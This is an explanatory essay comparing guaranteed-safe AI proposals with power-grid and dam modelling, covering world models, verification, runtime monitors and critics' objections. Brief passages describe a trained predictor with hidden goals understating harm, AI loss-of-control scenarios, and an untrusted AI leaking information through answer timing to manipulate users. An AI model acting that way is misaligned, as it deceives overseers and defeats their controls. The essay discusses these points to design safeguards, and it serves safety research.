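# Keeping the World Model Accurate in Guaranteed-Safe AI: Lessons from Power Grid Models

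## How an AI system is verified against a world model, and what a grid model is

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is either a proof that the system will never cause a given kind of harm or an upper bound on the probability that it will. It is derived from a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so it can be no more reliable than that model. Electric power grids have depended on models in much the same way for decades. Engineers simulate the grid to decide how much power a line may carry, and they have sometimes learned from a blackout that the simulation was wrong. Their experience provides evidence on how to keep such a model accurate and on the consequences of failing to do so.

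### A proof about a tank

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and defined its three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that shows, with a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier produces a *certificate*, which is evidence that other people can check. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

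The world model lets a proof cover the outcomes people care about, such as whether a tank overflows. Without one, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that a reading above 90 always leads to the command "close the valve". Proving that the tank does not overflow also requires a description of how closing the valve affects the water.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use exactly such a tank. Call the water level $x$, the brim $m$ and the net flow into the tank $f$, which is negative when the tank is draining. A controller measures the level, picks a flow, and does so again at most $\varepsilon$ seconds later. The world model is little more than the equation $x' = f$: the level changes at the rate of the flow. The safety specification is $0 \le x \le m$ at all times. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies

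$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

where $-1$ is the fastest the outlet can drain.

The proof assumes that the level is within bounds when the controller picks a flow. After $t$ seconds the level is $x + ft$. If $f$ is negative or zero, the water has not risen. If $f$ is positive, the level is at most $x + \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\cdot\varepsilon = m$, because $t$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The level cannot fall below zero because a tank cannot hold a negative amount of water. So the level is still within bounds when the controller next acts, and the same argument applies to every later cycle. For example, if a 100-litre tank holds 99 litres and the controller acts every two seconds, the rule allows a flow of at most half a litre per second, so the tank holds at most 100 litres two seconds later.

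The argument does not depend on how the controller picks its flow. The controller could be a simple timer or a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues count it as a strength of the approach that the guarantee can hold even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

The proof carries over to a real tank if the tank fits the model, but Mitsch and Platzer warn that otherwise it guarantees nothing. They point out that $x' = f$ ignores disturbances in the pipes and the effect of the water level on the flow. The model also has no leaks or stuck valves, and it uses one symbol, $x$, for both the water in the tank and the number the controller receives from its sensor.

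The upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri failed in this way on December 14, 2005. It had no spillway, so its safety depended on the pumps stopping in time. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports an investigation for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that licensed the plant. An operator shut down the last pump when the display showed the water at an elevation of 1,593.7 feet, just below the automatic cut-off at 1,594. The lowest point of the wall was at about 1,597 feet. But the pipes that housed the pressure sensors had shifted and pulled the sensors upward, so the reading was too low, and the water was actually at about 1,597.7 feet. It ran over the wall, the embankment gave way, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. Staff had noticed in October that the pipes were moving and had lowered the cut-off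 by two feet to compensate, but by December the error was about four feet.

Nobody had written a formal proof for Taum Sauk. Even a flawless proof that the pumps always stop before the water reaches the top of the wall would not have prevented the overflow.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give, and they ask that the model cover every effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. They also suggest a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model, and a *backup controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when they do not. For the tank, the monitor would compare each new level with the old level plus flow times time, allowing some slack. At Taum Sauk, such a monitor could have detected a discrepancy on the evening before the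 breach, when both pumps ran for about twelve minutes but the displayed level did not change. Hendron and colleagues estimate that it should have risen by about two feet.

### The first seconds after a generator fails

A grid's frequency is something like a water level, but it changes much faster. In a conventional power plant, steam, gas or falling water drives a turbine, which spins a heavy rotor, and the rotor's speed sets the frequency of the alternating current. Generators on the same alternating-current grid turn in step. According to Europhysics News (2025), the frequency is virtually the same from Portugal to Ukraine, and small differences disappear within seconds.

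Suppose a plant delivering 600 megawatts suddenly disconnects. Customers go on drawing the same power, and ERCOT's *An Introduction to BES Frequency Management after a Generator Trips Off-line* (2014), from the operator of the Texas grid, explains that the remaining generators make up the 600 megawatts instantly. No one has opened a valve yet, so the extra energy has to come from the spinning rotors. A rotor with moment of inertia $J$ and angular speed $\omega$ stores the energy $\tfrac{1}{2}J\omega^2$, and teaching slides from the university consortium PSERC (2022) describe this store as a buffer that covers the difference between the power going in and the power coming out:

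$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}J\omega^2\right) = P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}}.$$

The tank equation applies here too, with stored energy in place of water. As that energy drains, the rotors slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. Speed regulators on the turbines then let in more steam or water. This is meant to restore the balance between generation and consumption within 15 to 20 seconds, according to the University of Mostar's *Power system dynamics*. If the frequency drops too far before then, automatic devices cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

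Voltage, by contrast, can sag in one city while it holds up in the next. Alternating current carries two kinds of power. *Real power*, which lights lamps and turns motors, flows when the current rises and falls in phase with the voltage, as Physics Today's *Getting a grip on the electrical grid* explains. *Reactive power* belongs to the out-of-phase part of the current. It does no net work, but motors and long lines need it for their magnetic fields, and the voltage drops where it runs short. It is hard to send over long distances, so generators and special equipment have to supply it near where it is needed, which engineers call voltage support. A shortage can build slowly. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) recounts that in New York in 1977, the voltage collapsed completely 59 minutes after the lightning stroke that began the trouble.

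Generators that turn in step can also swing around their common speed, rather like weights joined by springs. In the slowest of these swings, the generators in one part of a grid speed up while those in another part slow down, and power surges back and forth along the lines between them. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, an Indian course text, reports that a small disturbance anywhere in the system can set off such a swing, and that engineers in the Pacific Northwest saw very slow ones, lasting 17 to 25 seconds each, as early as 1950. A simple description of the surge on a line is

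$$\Delta P(t) = A\,e^{-\sigma t}\cos(2\pi\nu t),$$

where $A$ is its initial size, $\nu$ is the number of swings per second and $\sigma$ is the *damping*, which measures how fast the oscillation dies away. With positive damping the swings shrink. With negative damping they grow until something disconnects. The sign of $\sigma$ depends on the settings of many controllers and on how heavily the lines are loaded, so a grid that was stable in the morning may not be stable in the afternoon.

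A *relay* usually does the disconnecting. It measures current and voltage and opens a switch when they look dangerous to the equipment it protects, but its settings can be wrong for the grid as a whole. In November 1965, five lines carrying power towards Toronto disconnected one after another. Hauer and Dagle explain that backup relays had thresholds below the high but still safe loads of recent months, and that the operators did not know this. The power surged back into New York State, and the blackout affected some 30 million people.

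Newer plants can also behave unexpectedly. An *inverter-based resource* is a solar, wind or battery plant that connects through power electronics, and software largely determines how it behaves. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) notes that most of these plants can react almost instantly to changes on the grid, and that some, because of how they are configured, cut their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency changes. Those plants can therefore make a disturbance worse just when the grid most needs their power.

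### What the grid model contains and who supplies it

Engineers predict all this with a *dynamic model*, a set of equations for how a grid's voltages, frequency and power flows change in the seconds and minutes after a disturbance. *Power System Model Validation* (2010), published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for FERC to approve, describes what goes into such a model. Engineers start with a "powerflow" model, which represents the grid in a steady state and includes the electrical properties of every line and transformer, the output of every generator and the demand at every substation. They then add equations for the parts that move or react: generators with their speed and voltage controls, power-electronic equipment on the lines, and the loads. The effects of interest take from a few hundredths of a second to many seconds.

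Loads are the difficult part to model because no one can list every appliance in a city. Modellers traditionally treat demand as a mixture of three simple types. If the voltage drops by 10 percent, a constant-impedance load draws 81 percent of its former power, a constant-current load draws 90 percent, and a constant-power load still draws 100 percent. In the model, the choice of mixture therefore determines how much a voltage drop reduces demand and so eases the strain on the grid. None of the three types can represent an air conditioner whose motor stalls, and NERC was already warning in 2010 that such static models were increasingly inadequate.

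A grid model combines contributions from many companies that mostly know only their own equipment. The company that owns a power plant, the *generator owner*, supplies the model of that plant to the *transmission planner*, which uses it in grid studies. In its 2026 order, FERC estimated that the United States had 1,834 generator owners and 208 transmission planners.

Operators then use the model to set limits on how much power a group of lines can safely carry. An engineer simulates the sudden loss of a large line or generator, checks whether the voltages recover and the swings die away, then raises the flow and repeats the test. The limit that the control room must respect is the highest flow at which the simulated grid survives every disturbance on the list, less a margin. A pessimistic model leaves lines underused and leads companies to build new ones they do not need, while an optimistic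 model permits flows that the real grid cannot survive, as happened in the western blackouts of 1996.

### Three kinds of check, and one confusing word

People who work with either sort of model do three quite different things that everyday speech would call checking.

*Formal verification* is proof that a system has some property according to a model. The argument about the tank is an example, and it can be carried out without examining a real tank. *Model validation* compares a model's output with measurements of the real system. For the tank, this means filling it, recording the level, and seeing whether the equation predicted it. A *settings check* confirms from documents that a model's structure and parameters match the installed equipment, for example that the model uses the brim height given in the tank's drawings.

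US grid standards, however, call the settings check "model verification". The definitions that FERC approved in 2026 use this term for a review of design and settings documents, and reserve "model validation" for the comparison with measurements. Older grid documents use the terms more loosely. *Recent Changes Affecting MOD-026-1* (Castellanos, 2025) describes the purpose of the previous standard as to "verify" that models accurately represent system behaviour, which sounds more like validation. A grid engineer and a computer scientist can therefore agree that a model needs verification but mean different work. From here on, "verification" alone means formal verification.

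A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. Taum Sauk had backup probes meant to stop the pumps if the main sensors failed. A drawing showed them at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet, low enough for water to reach both before it reached the lowest part of the wall. After the breach, Hendron and colleagues found them more than half a foot higher. A settings check that relied on the drawing would have found nothing wrong. Raising the water until it touched the probes and comparing its height with the lowest part of the wall would have exposed the problem.

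### The same step from model to world

In both fields, people draw a safety conclusion from a model and then apply it to the world. The parts correspond fairly closely.

| Part | Tank | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The level changes at the rate of the flow | Dynamic model of lines, generators, controls and loads |
| Safety specification | The level stays between empty and the brim | After each listed disturbance, voltage and frequency recover and swings die away |
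| Verifier | Proof covering every permitted flow | Simulation of each listed disturbance |
| Certificate | A proof that a computer can check | The study behind a limit on power flows |

Grid practice differs most from the guaranteed-safe AI proposal in its verifier. A grid study tests only the disturbances on a list, while a proof covers every case the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with a standardised set of tests at level 2, and want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, so grid practice falls well short. A better verifier would cover the disturbances that the list leaves out, but even a rigorous proof would not correct a model that differs from how the plant actually behaves.

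Grid engineers have therefore had to work out who should validate the model, given that plant owners know their equipment and planners have to rely on what the owners send. They have also had to decide how often to repeat the validation, because a software change can alter how a plant responds. And they have needed ways to detect a *mismatch*, a difference between model and world large enough to change a safety conclusion, even though the disturbance that would reveal it may not come for years. Anyone who relies on a certificate to deploy an AI system will have to answer the same three questions.

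## The case for an explicit, audited world model

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI accept that a proof can fail when its world model is wrong. They want an explicit model anyway, because every other way of showing that an AI system is safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and those assumptions are harder to find and question.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. An engineer who concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles is assuming that traffic will stay as it was during the test. But people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they know them better. In a guaranteed-safe design, the world model would include the assumptions about how other drivers behave, and a regulator could read them and object. Developers in other safety-critical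 industries already have to state the assumptions behind their risk estimates, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI.

How much this helps depends on the kind of error. A reader of the tank equation $x' = f$ can notice that $x$ stands for both the water and the sensor reading, and ask what happens if the two differ. But no term stands for the pipes that hold the sensor, so the reader would have to think of those unprompted.

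In a rival approach, researchers would extract a readable set of rules from the AI system itself and prove the guarantee about those rules, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that this may be easier where researchers cannot build a good world model, but point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They leave the question of which approach is easier in a given field to experiment. Chess is a favourable example, though, because people invented its rules, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for how a city uses electricity.

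### From a black box to the laws of physics

World models differ greatly in how far anyone can check them. The ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues runs from level 0 to level 5.

A level 0 system has no world model. Its assumptions are hidden in its training data and in the way developers built it, so an inspector can only test its behaviour.

Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. For the tank, this could be a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict the next water level. An inspector can compare its predictions with further recordings but cannot see the reasons for them, and so has little idea how accurate the network will be at water levels outside the recordings. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations.

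Level 2 is a machine-learned system that generates *probabilistic causal models*, which are explicit accounts of what causes what and how likely each effect is. It may generate too many for anyone to read, so inspectors would take models that scientists have already published and check that the system assigns them enough credence. If it rated the textbook formula for water draining from a tank as almost impossible, something would be wrong. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the system could assign enough credence to the textbook formula and still assign some to many bad alternatives.

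At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full, whether people or machines wrote them. For the tank, they could require separate variables for the water and the sensor reading, and ask how likely the two are to differ. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write such models as *probabilistic programs*, computer code that includes random choices. This code should be fairly readable, since the language models learned from human programmers. The hard part would be making it predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify what a full audit includes, including whether the experts must compare the model with measurements. Without that comparison, an audit is more like a settings check than model validation.

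A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a *sound abstraction* of the fundamental laws of physics. An abstraction replaces detailed states with coarser ones, for example by recording only which 20-litre band the water level is in. It is sound if it allows every move that the detailed system can make. If the water can rise from the 60–80 band into the 80–100 band within one cycle, the coarse model has to include that step. Write $f$ for the detailed dynamics, $g$ for the coarse dynamics and $a$ for the relation between detailed and coarse states. The condition, read from left to right, is

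$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g.$$

If the detailed model can move from one state to another, the coarse model must be able to move from the coarse version of the first state to the coarse version of the second. A proof that the coarse model never overflows then holds for the detailed model too.

This would require immense computation. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce it by stacking approximate models, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They also acknowledge that physics alone is not enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. Similarly, no one could have worked out from physics alone where the sensor pipes at Taum Sauk were in December 2005.

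Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification must hold in every possible world. "A reading above 90 always leads to the command to close the valve" can meet that standard, while "the tank does not overflow" fails because the valve is stuck in some possible world. Nobody has to check a model at this level, but the guarantee covers few of the outcomes people care about.

One system can combine models from different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. A guarantee that depends on both is only as trustworthy as the looser model.

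### Carrying uncertainty into the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. For instance, if engineers can bound the chance that the model is wrong at each step, they can lower the promised probability of safety to match. This is their reply to the common objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough.

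Some uncertainty has no sensible probability attached. *Knightian uncertainty* is the name for this, and a model can represent it as a set of possibilities with no weights. The formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give allows for both kinds. A world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

which takes the current state of the world and the AI system's action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state.

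They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose instead that the world model list a set of things each person might do, and that the verifier have to show that the system is safe for all of them.

The tank shows how this works. Suppose that people can also pour water in by hand, and all anyone knows is that they add between 0 and $d$ litres per second. The controller's rule becomes

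$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} - d,$$

with $m$ again the brim. Whatever people do within that range, the total flow into the tank is at most $\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$, so the original proof still works, and it needs no theory of why people pour. The controller pays for this with a tighter limit. With 99 litres in a 100-litre tank and a two-second cycle, a $d$ of 0.3 cuts the highest permitted flow from 0.5 to 0.2 litres per second. If $d$ is above 1, a full tank leaves the controller with no permitted flow at all, because the outlet drains only one litre per second.

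The range is an assumption too. If it is too narrow, someone will eventually go outside it, but if it is too wide, the verifier will reject every useful controller.

### Does a dangerous AI imply an accurate model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give another answer to the complexity objection. In many of the most concerning loss-of-control scenarios, an AI system devises complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which it could hardly do if the world were too complex to predict. They argue that if AI systems can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

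This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that accurate prediction is impossible in principle, but it does not show that the AI system's overseers would have a model they could audit. The system's predictive ability might be spread across billions of numerical weights, which would leave them with a black-box simulator. Getting such a system to report what it internally represents, and not merely what a person would say, is a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio presents a method that would only partly solve this problem, because the system would not lie but might withhold what it knows.

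Carrying out a plan also takes less foresight than guaranteeing safety. A driver can reliably cross a city without predicting the traffic, by reacting to it on the way. A dangerous AI system could do the same, and it would need only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every case. Some harm requires no foresight at all. For example, a solar plant can endanger a grid if a badly chosen setting makes it disconnect at the wrong moment.

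The argument is stronger if AI systems can write down what they have learned in a form that people can check. That is partly why proponents put so much effort into readable modelling languages.

### A distribution over theories in place of one model

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would not rely on any single world model. An AI system would learn many theories $T$ from data $D$, weight each by how well the data support it, and average their predictions:

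$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T),$$

where $a$ is a proposed action. Suppose that theories in which the tank's sensor is accurate hold 90 percent of the weight and predict no overflow, while theories in which it reads too low hold 10 percent and give an even chance of one. The average is 0.05, which may well be too high to go ahead. A planner who trusted only the likeliest theory would have seen no risk. But if the theories with a faulty sensor had almost no weight, the average would have been close to zero too.

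Nobody can compute this sum exactly for realistic problems, so Bengio would train neural networks to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues place the result at level 2, or at level 4 if it passes further checks.

Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* that Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system. The system is called Scientist AI because it is meant to explain the world without acting on it. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), the 2025 design had two parts, a world model and an inference engine that draws conclusions from it, and Bengio planned to use neural networks for both in the short term.

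*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. A trained Predictor gives a probability for any plain-language statement that is either true or false. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If an engineer's report states that the sensor pipes are secure, the data record that the engineer wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the pipes are secure. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for separating facts from claims but do not yet have a finished algorithm for it.

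Before releasing an answer, the Predictor also compares the probability of harm if it answers with the probability if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the *log-odds* of harm, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, by more than a threshold $\alpha$. For example, going from a 1 percent to a 2 percent chance of harm raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

Bengio and colleagues worry that training could produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which would then understate harm to get its way. They therefore rule out any training signal that depends on what the Predictor's answers bring about in the world. They then prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

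$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training could increase that share. The bound is useful only if both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training never rewards.

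The theorem does not establish that the Predictor is right about the world, because it measures danger by the *posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be too thin for even that reasoner to recognise a hazard. Averaging over theories protects against overconfidence in one model, but not against a danger for which the data contain little evidence. The Predictor can list the statements behind an answer for an auditor to read, but Bengio and colleagues concede that it might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

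Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same mathematics could produce an AI agent with similar guarantees. The interviewer, Wiblin, notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

### Safeguards for when the model is wrong

Proponents do not expect audits to catch every error, so Dalrymple and colleagues add the runtime monitor and the backup controller. Nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has a shorter safety specification and its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A backup that relied on the same assumptions as the main controller could fail at the same time.

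*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related theoretical agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal has become risky. The paper proves that the agent's own planning will not trigger any event of a given simple kind before a mentor does. It leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time. When the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A short period makes the proof easier, since the proof doesn't have to cover as much of the future, and it leaves less time for the world to drift away from the model.

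The renewal helps against drift only if someone updates the model first. If the verifier uses the same equations as before, it will reach the same answer. At Taum Sauk, a monthly proof that the pumps would stop in time could have succeeded in October, November and December while the sensors moved further out of place. Each renewal of a time-limited deployment therefore needs a new comparison of the model with measurements, as well as a new proof.

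### ARIA's programme, from grid balancing to cybersecurity

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) while directing the programme. Advanced AI systems would help experts write a world model and search for proofs. A "gatekeeper" would then keep an autonomous AI system within agreed limits. Teams of humans would have to audit the world model because it was to serve as the "root of trust", the part that everything else relies on being correct. Dalrymple aimed for levels 2 to 4, although a level 2 model does not require a full human audit.

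Dalrymple was looking for problems that scientists already understand and can measure well, where the outcome is not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and where doubts about reliability keep AI from being used. The suggested applications included balancing the grid and keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. Dalrymple thus saw an outdated grid model as a problem that the new tools might help solve, as well as a threat to their guarantees.

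ARIA later funded work of this kind. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project to give power system operators enough confidence to use *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which many AI programs learn by trial and error to coordinate. Here, the programs would make electricity supply and demand more flexible. The university's *SAGEflex safeguarded AI agents for grid edge flexibility* explains that operators have not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees.

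In November 2025 the programme changed course. ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, but it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the required abilities would probably soon arrive without ARIA's help. The programme would concentrate on the tools for modelling and proof, and extend them to software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the signals that power grids and other critical infrastructure increasingly send over the internet instead of dedicated wires. The project could still benefit grids by securing their communications, but it would not address their physical behaviour.

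Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann in 2026, after almost three years (ARIA, 2026). *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, gives a further reason for the change: an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, with the hope of extending to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools mature. Grid balancing remains on the list of possible benefits.

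Ammann keeps much of the original thinking about world models. As AI systems take over proving, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit these carefully. The plan still includes runtime monitors, and physical systems could combine one with a main controller and a backup. Ammann is more cautious about some other uses. Directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, so the programme is exploring machine-learned certificates that a simple program checks. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, the aim may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent.

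According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding and an open call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Applicants must state the assumptions behind their proofs, including what an attacker can do, and a separate team will try to break each system.

Software of this kind still needs a small world model, consisting mainly of limits on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. Even this model can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. But a hired team can look for such gaps as soon as the software is ready, and the software's funded developers work in eight-week cycles. By contrast, grid engineers may have to wait years for a disturbance to reveal an error in their model.

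## The case that the world model is the weak point

Sceptics of guaranteed-safe AI, few of whom object to formal verification itself, argue that it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that proponents have just "moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, whose software-testing library has about a million users, would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

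*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the case at greater length. The essay and later work give four arguments. First, a proof is about symbols, not physical things. Second, nobody can measure the state of the world well enough to initialize the model correctly. Third, no models of biology or human behaviour are good enough. Fourth, people trust a certificate more than the model behind it deserves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers most of these arguments, with mixed success.

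### A proof about a lander's computer

Dickson's example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of an onboard landing computer had no errors for any legal input. The proof did not cover the descent itself, or even whether a defective transistor might stop the computer. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software faults make up about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission, so flawless software would still leave the other four-fifths. Dickson knows of no machine in the physical world with a guarantee of the kind proponents want. Such a guarantee would be very valuable even without any worries about AI, so the lack of known examples is a reason for doubt.

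Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. The guarantee holds as long as the real behaviour falls within the model's bounds. Ammann calls such a model a sound over-approximation.

This answers the objection that a model has to copy the world to be useful, but it does not explain how anyone would know that the model is sound. A proof of soundness, like the one at level 4 of the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, compares a coarse model with a more detailed one. Someone still has to check the most detailed model against measurements of the world, and no set of measurements covers every future case, so even a forecast of "below 50", though safer than "43", could be wrong.

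Dickson also accuses proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper does not promise this, since a safety specification may allow some probability of harm. Ammann's example is a proof that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of overheating. The correction is fair, but a bound of 1 percent depends on the world model as much as a bound of zero does.

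Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if proponents really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because if the guarantee is "safe as long as the model holds", the monitor is useful for checking whether the model still holds. The remark is a fair criticism of anyone who advertises the guarantee without stating the condition.

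### Where the model has to start

To predict exactly what a system will do, a model needs the right starting values as well as correct equations. Dickson argues that collecting those values is often the hardest and most expensive part. He cites a map that Google scientists helped make of one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole. The map shows about 57,000 cells and takes up 1.4 petabytes. One of the scientists thinks a map of the whole brain is unlikely in the next few decades.

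Ammann answers that only a precise prediction needs precise starting values. The tank bears this out. Suppose the sensor reading $\hat{x}$ can be wrong by up to $e$ litres in either direction. The real level is then at most $\hat{x} + e$, and the controller is safe if it limits the flow to

$$f \le \frac{m-\hat{x}-e}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the reading is 99 litres in a 100-litre tank, the cycle is two seconds and $e$ is 0.4, the highest permitted flow falls from 0.5 to 0.3 litres per second, and calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the true level.

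Somebody does have to know $e$. The staff at Taum Sauk allowed for a sensor error of two feet, but the actual error was about four. An allowance of four feet would have stopped the last pump in time.

The reply also depends on errors growing slowly. If a small error doubles every $\tau$ seconds, an initial error $\delta$ reaches the largest tolerable size $\Delta$ after

$$t = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

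A sensor ten times as accurate adds only about $3.3\,\tau$ to that time, or a little over three minutes if errors double every minute. Systems that behave like this are called chaotic, and Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe AI is a poor fit for problems where chaotic systems dominate.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods for such reasons. Ammann thinks short periods may be enough, and describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the system will stay, for the next two steps or so, in a state from which the backup controller can bring it to safety. The verifier doesn't have to show that the main controller is safe in the long run. If the prediction shows the system leaving the region of recoverable states, the backup takes over before it does. This works well for a tank, where the backup can close the inlet and open the outlet, but it doesn't help once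 a virus has escaped from a laboratory, because no controller can bring it back.

### Viruses and minds

The sceptics' case is strongest for living things. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus will do to people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Before co-authoring the 2024 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA to order should not run without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

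Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, says that critics have the wrong proof in mind. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine cannot make any others. The proof is about the machine, which engineers can model far better than a human body. The board does not have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do, because it can leave that sequence off the list. This reply succeeds, but it means every new sequence must wait for approval.

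Ammann's own suggestion is more ambitious. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by pairing each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking that no pair lets the virus in. Each check would involve a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The test would be conservative and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

The checks would have to be very accurate because there are so many pairs to check. Suppose a sequence codes for 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds on their surface, which makes 50,000 pairs. If the model wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand, a harmless sequence will set off about 50 alarms, and the machine will refuse to make almost anything. Making the model less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but increase the risk of missing a dangerous pair. The test also covers only one kind of harm.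 A sequence that codes for a poison can do harm without entering a cell by itself. Ammann grants that the full scheme, which includes a stock of antibodies against every flagged protein, is beyond current abilities.

Human behaviour is even harder to model. *AI and World Models* argues that a certifiable system needs models of the social and mental worlds as well as a stable model of the physical one. Dickson points out that a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context, so the builder of a world model for a chatbot would not know whose minds to include.

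A commenter on Ammann's reply, who has worked on program synthesis, asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The best answer in the discussion starts from Ammann's idea that if the verifier proves a solution is the only correct one, an untrusted AI system can convey at most one bit of information, by giving the answer or withholding it. Another commenter suggests assuming that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than some number $N$ of bits, and limiting how often they use the system. But this commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for $N$ and that the system could leak more information through how long it takes to answer. The method also does not fit many useful requests, such as for advice or a design, because they have more than one good answer.

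Ammann largely concedes the point. Guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising route to safe chatbots, or to anything that depends on what particular individuals do. It suits problems where people's actions average out. If a million households used electricity independently, and each one's demand typically varied by as much as its average, their total would vary by only about 0.1 percent. That calculation no longer applies when a heatwave makes them all switch on their air conditioners.

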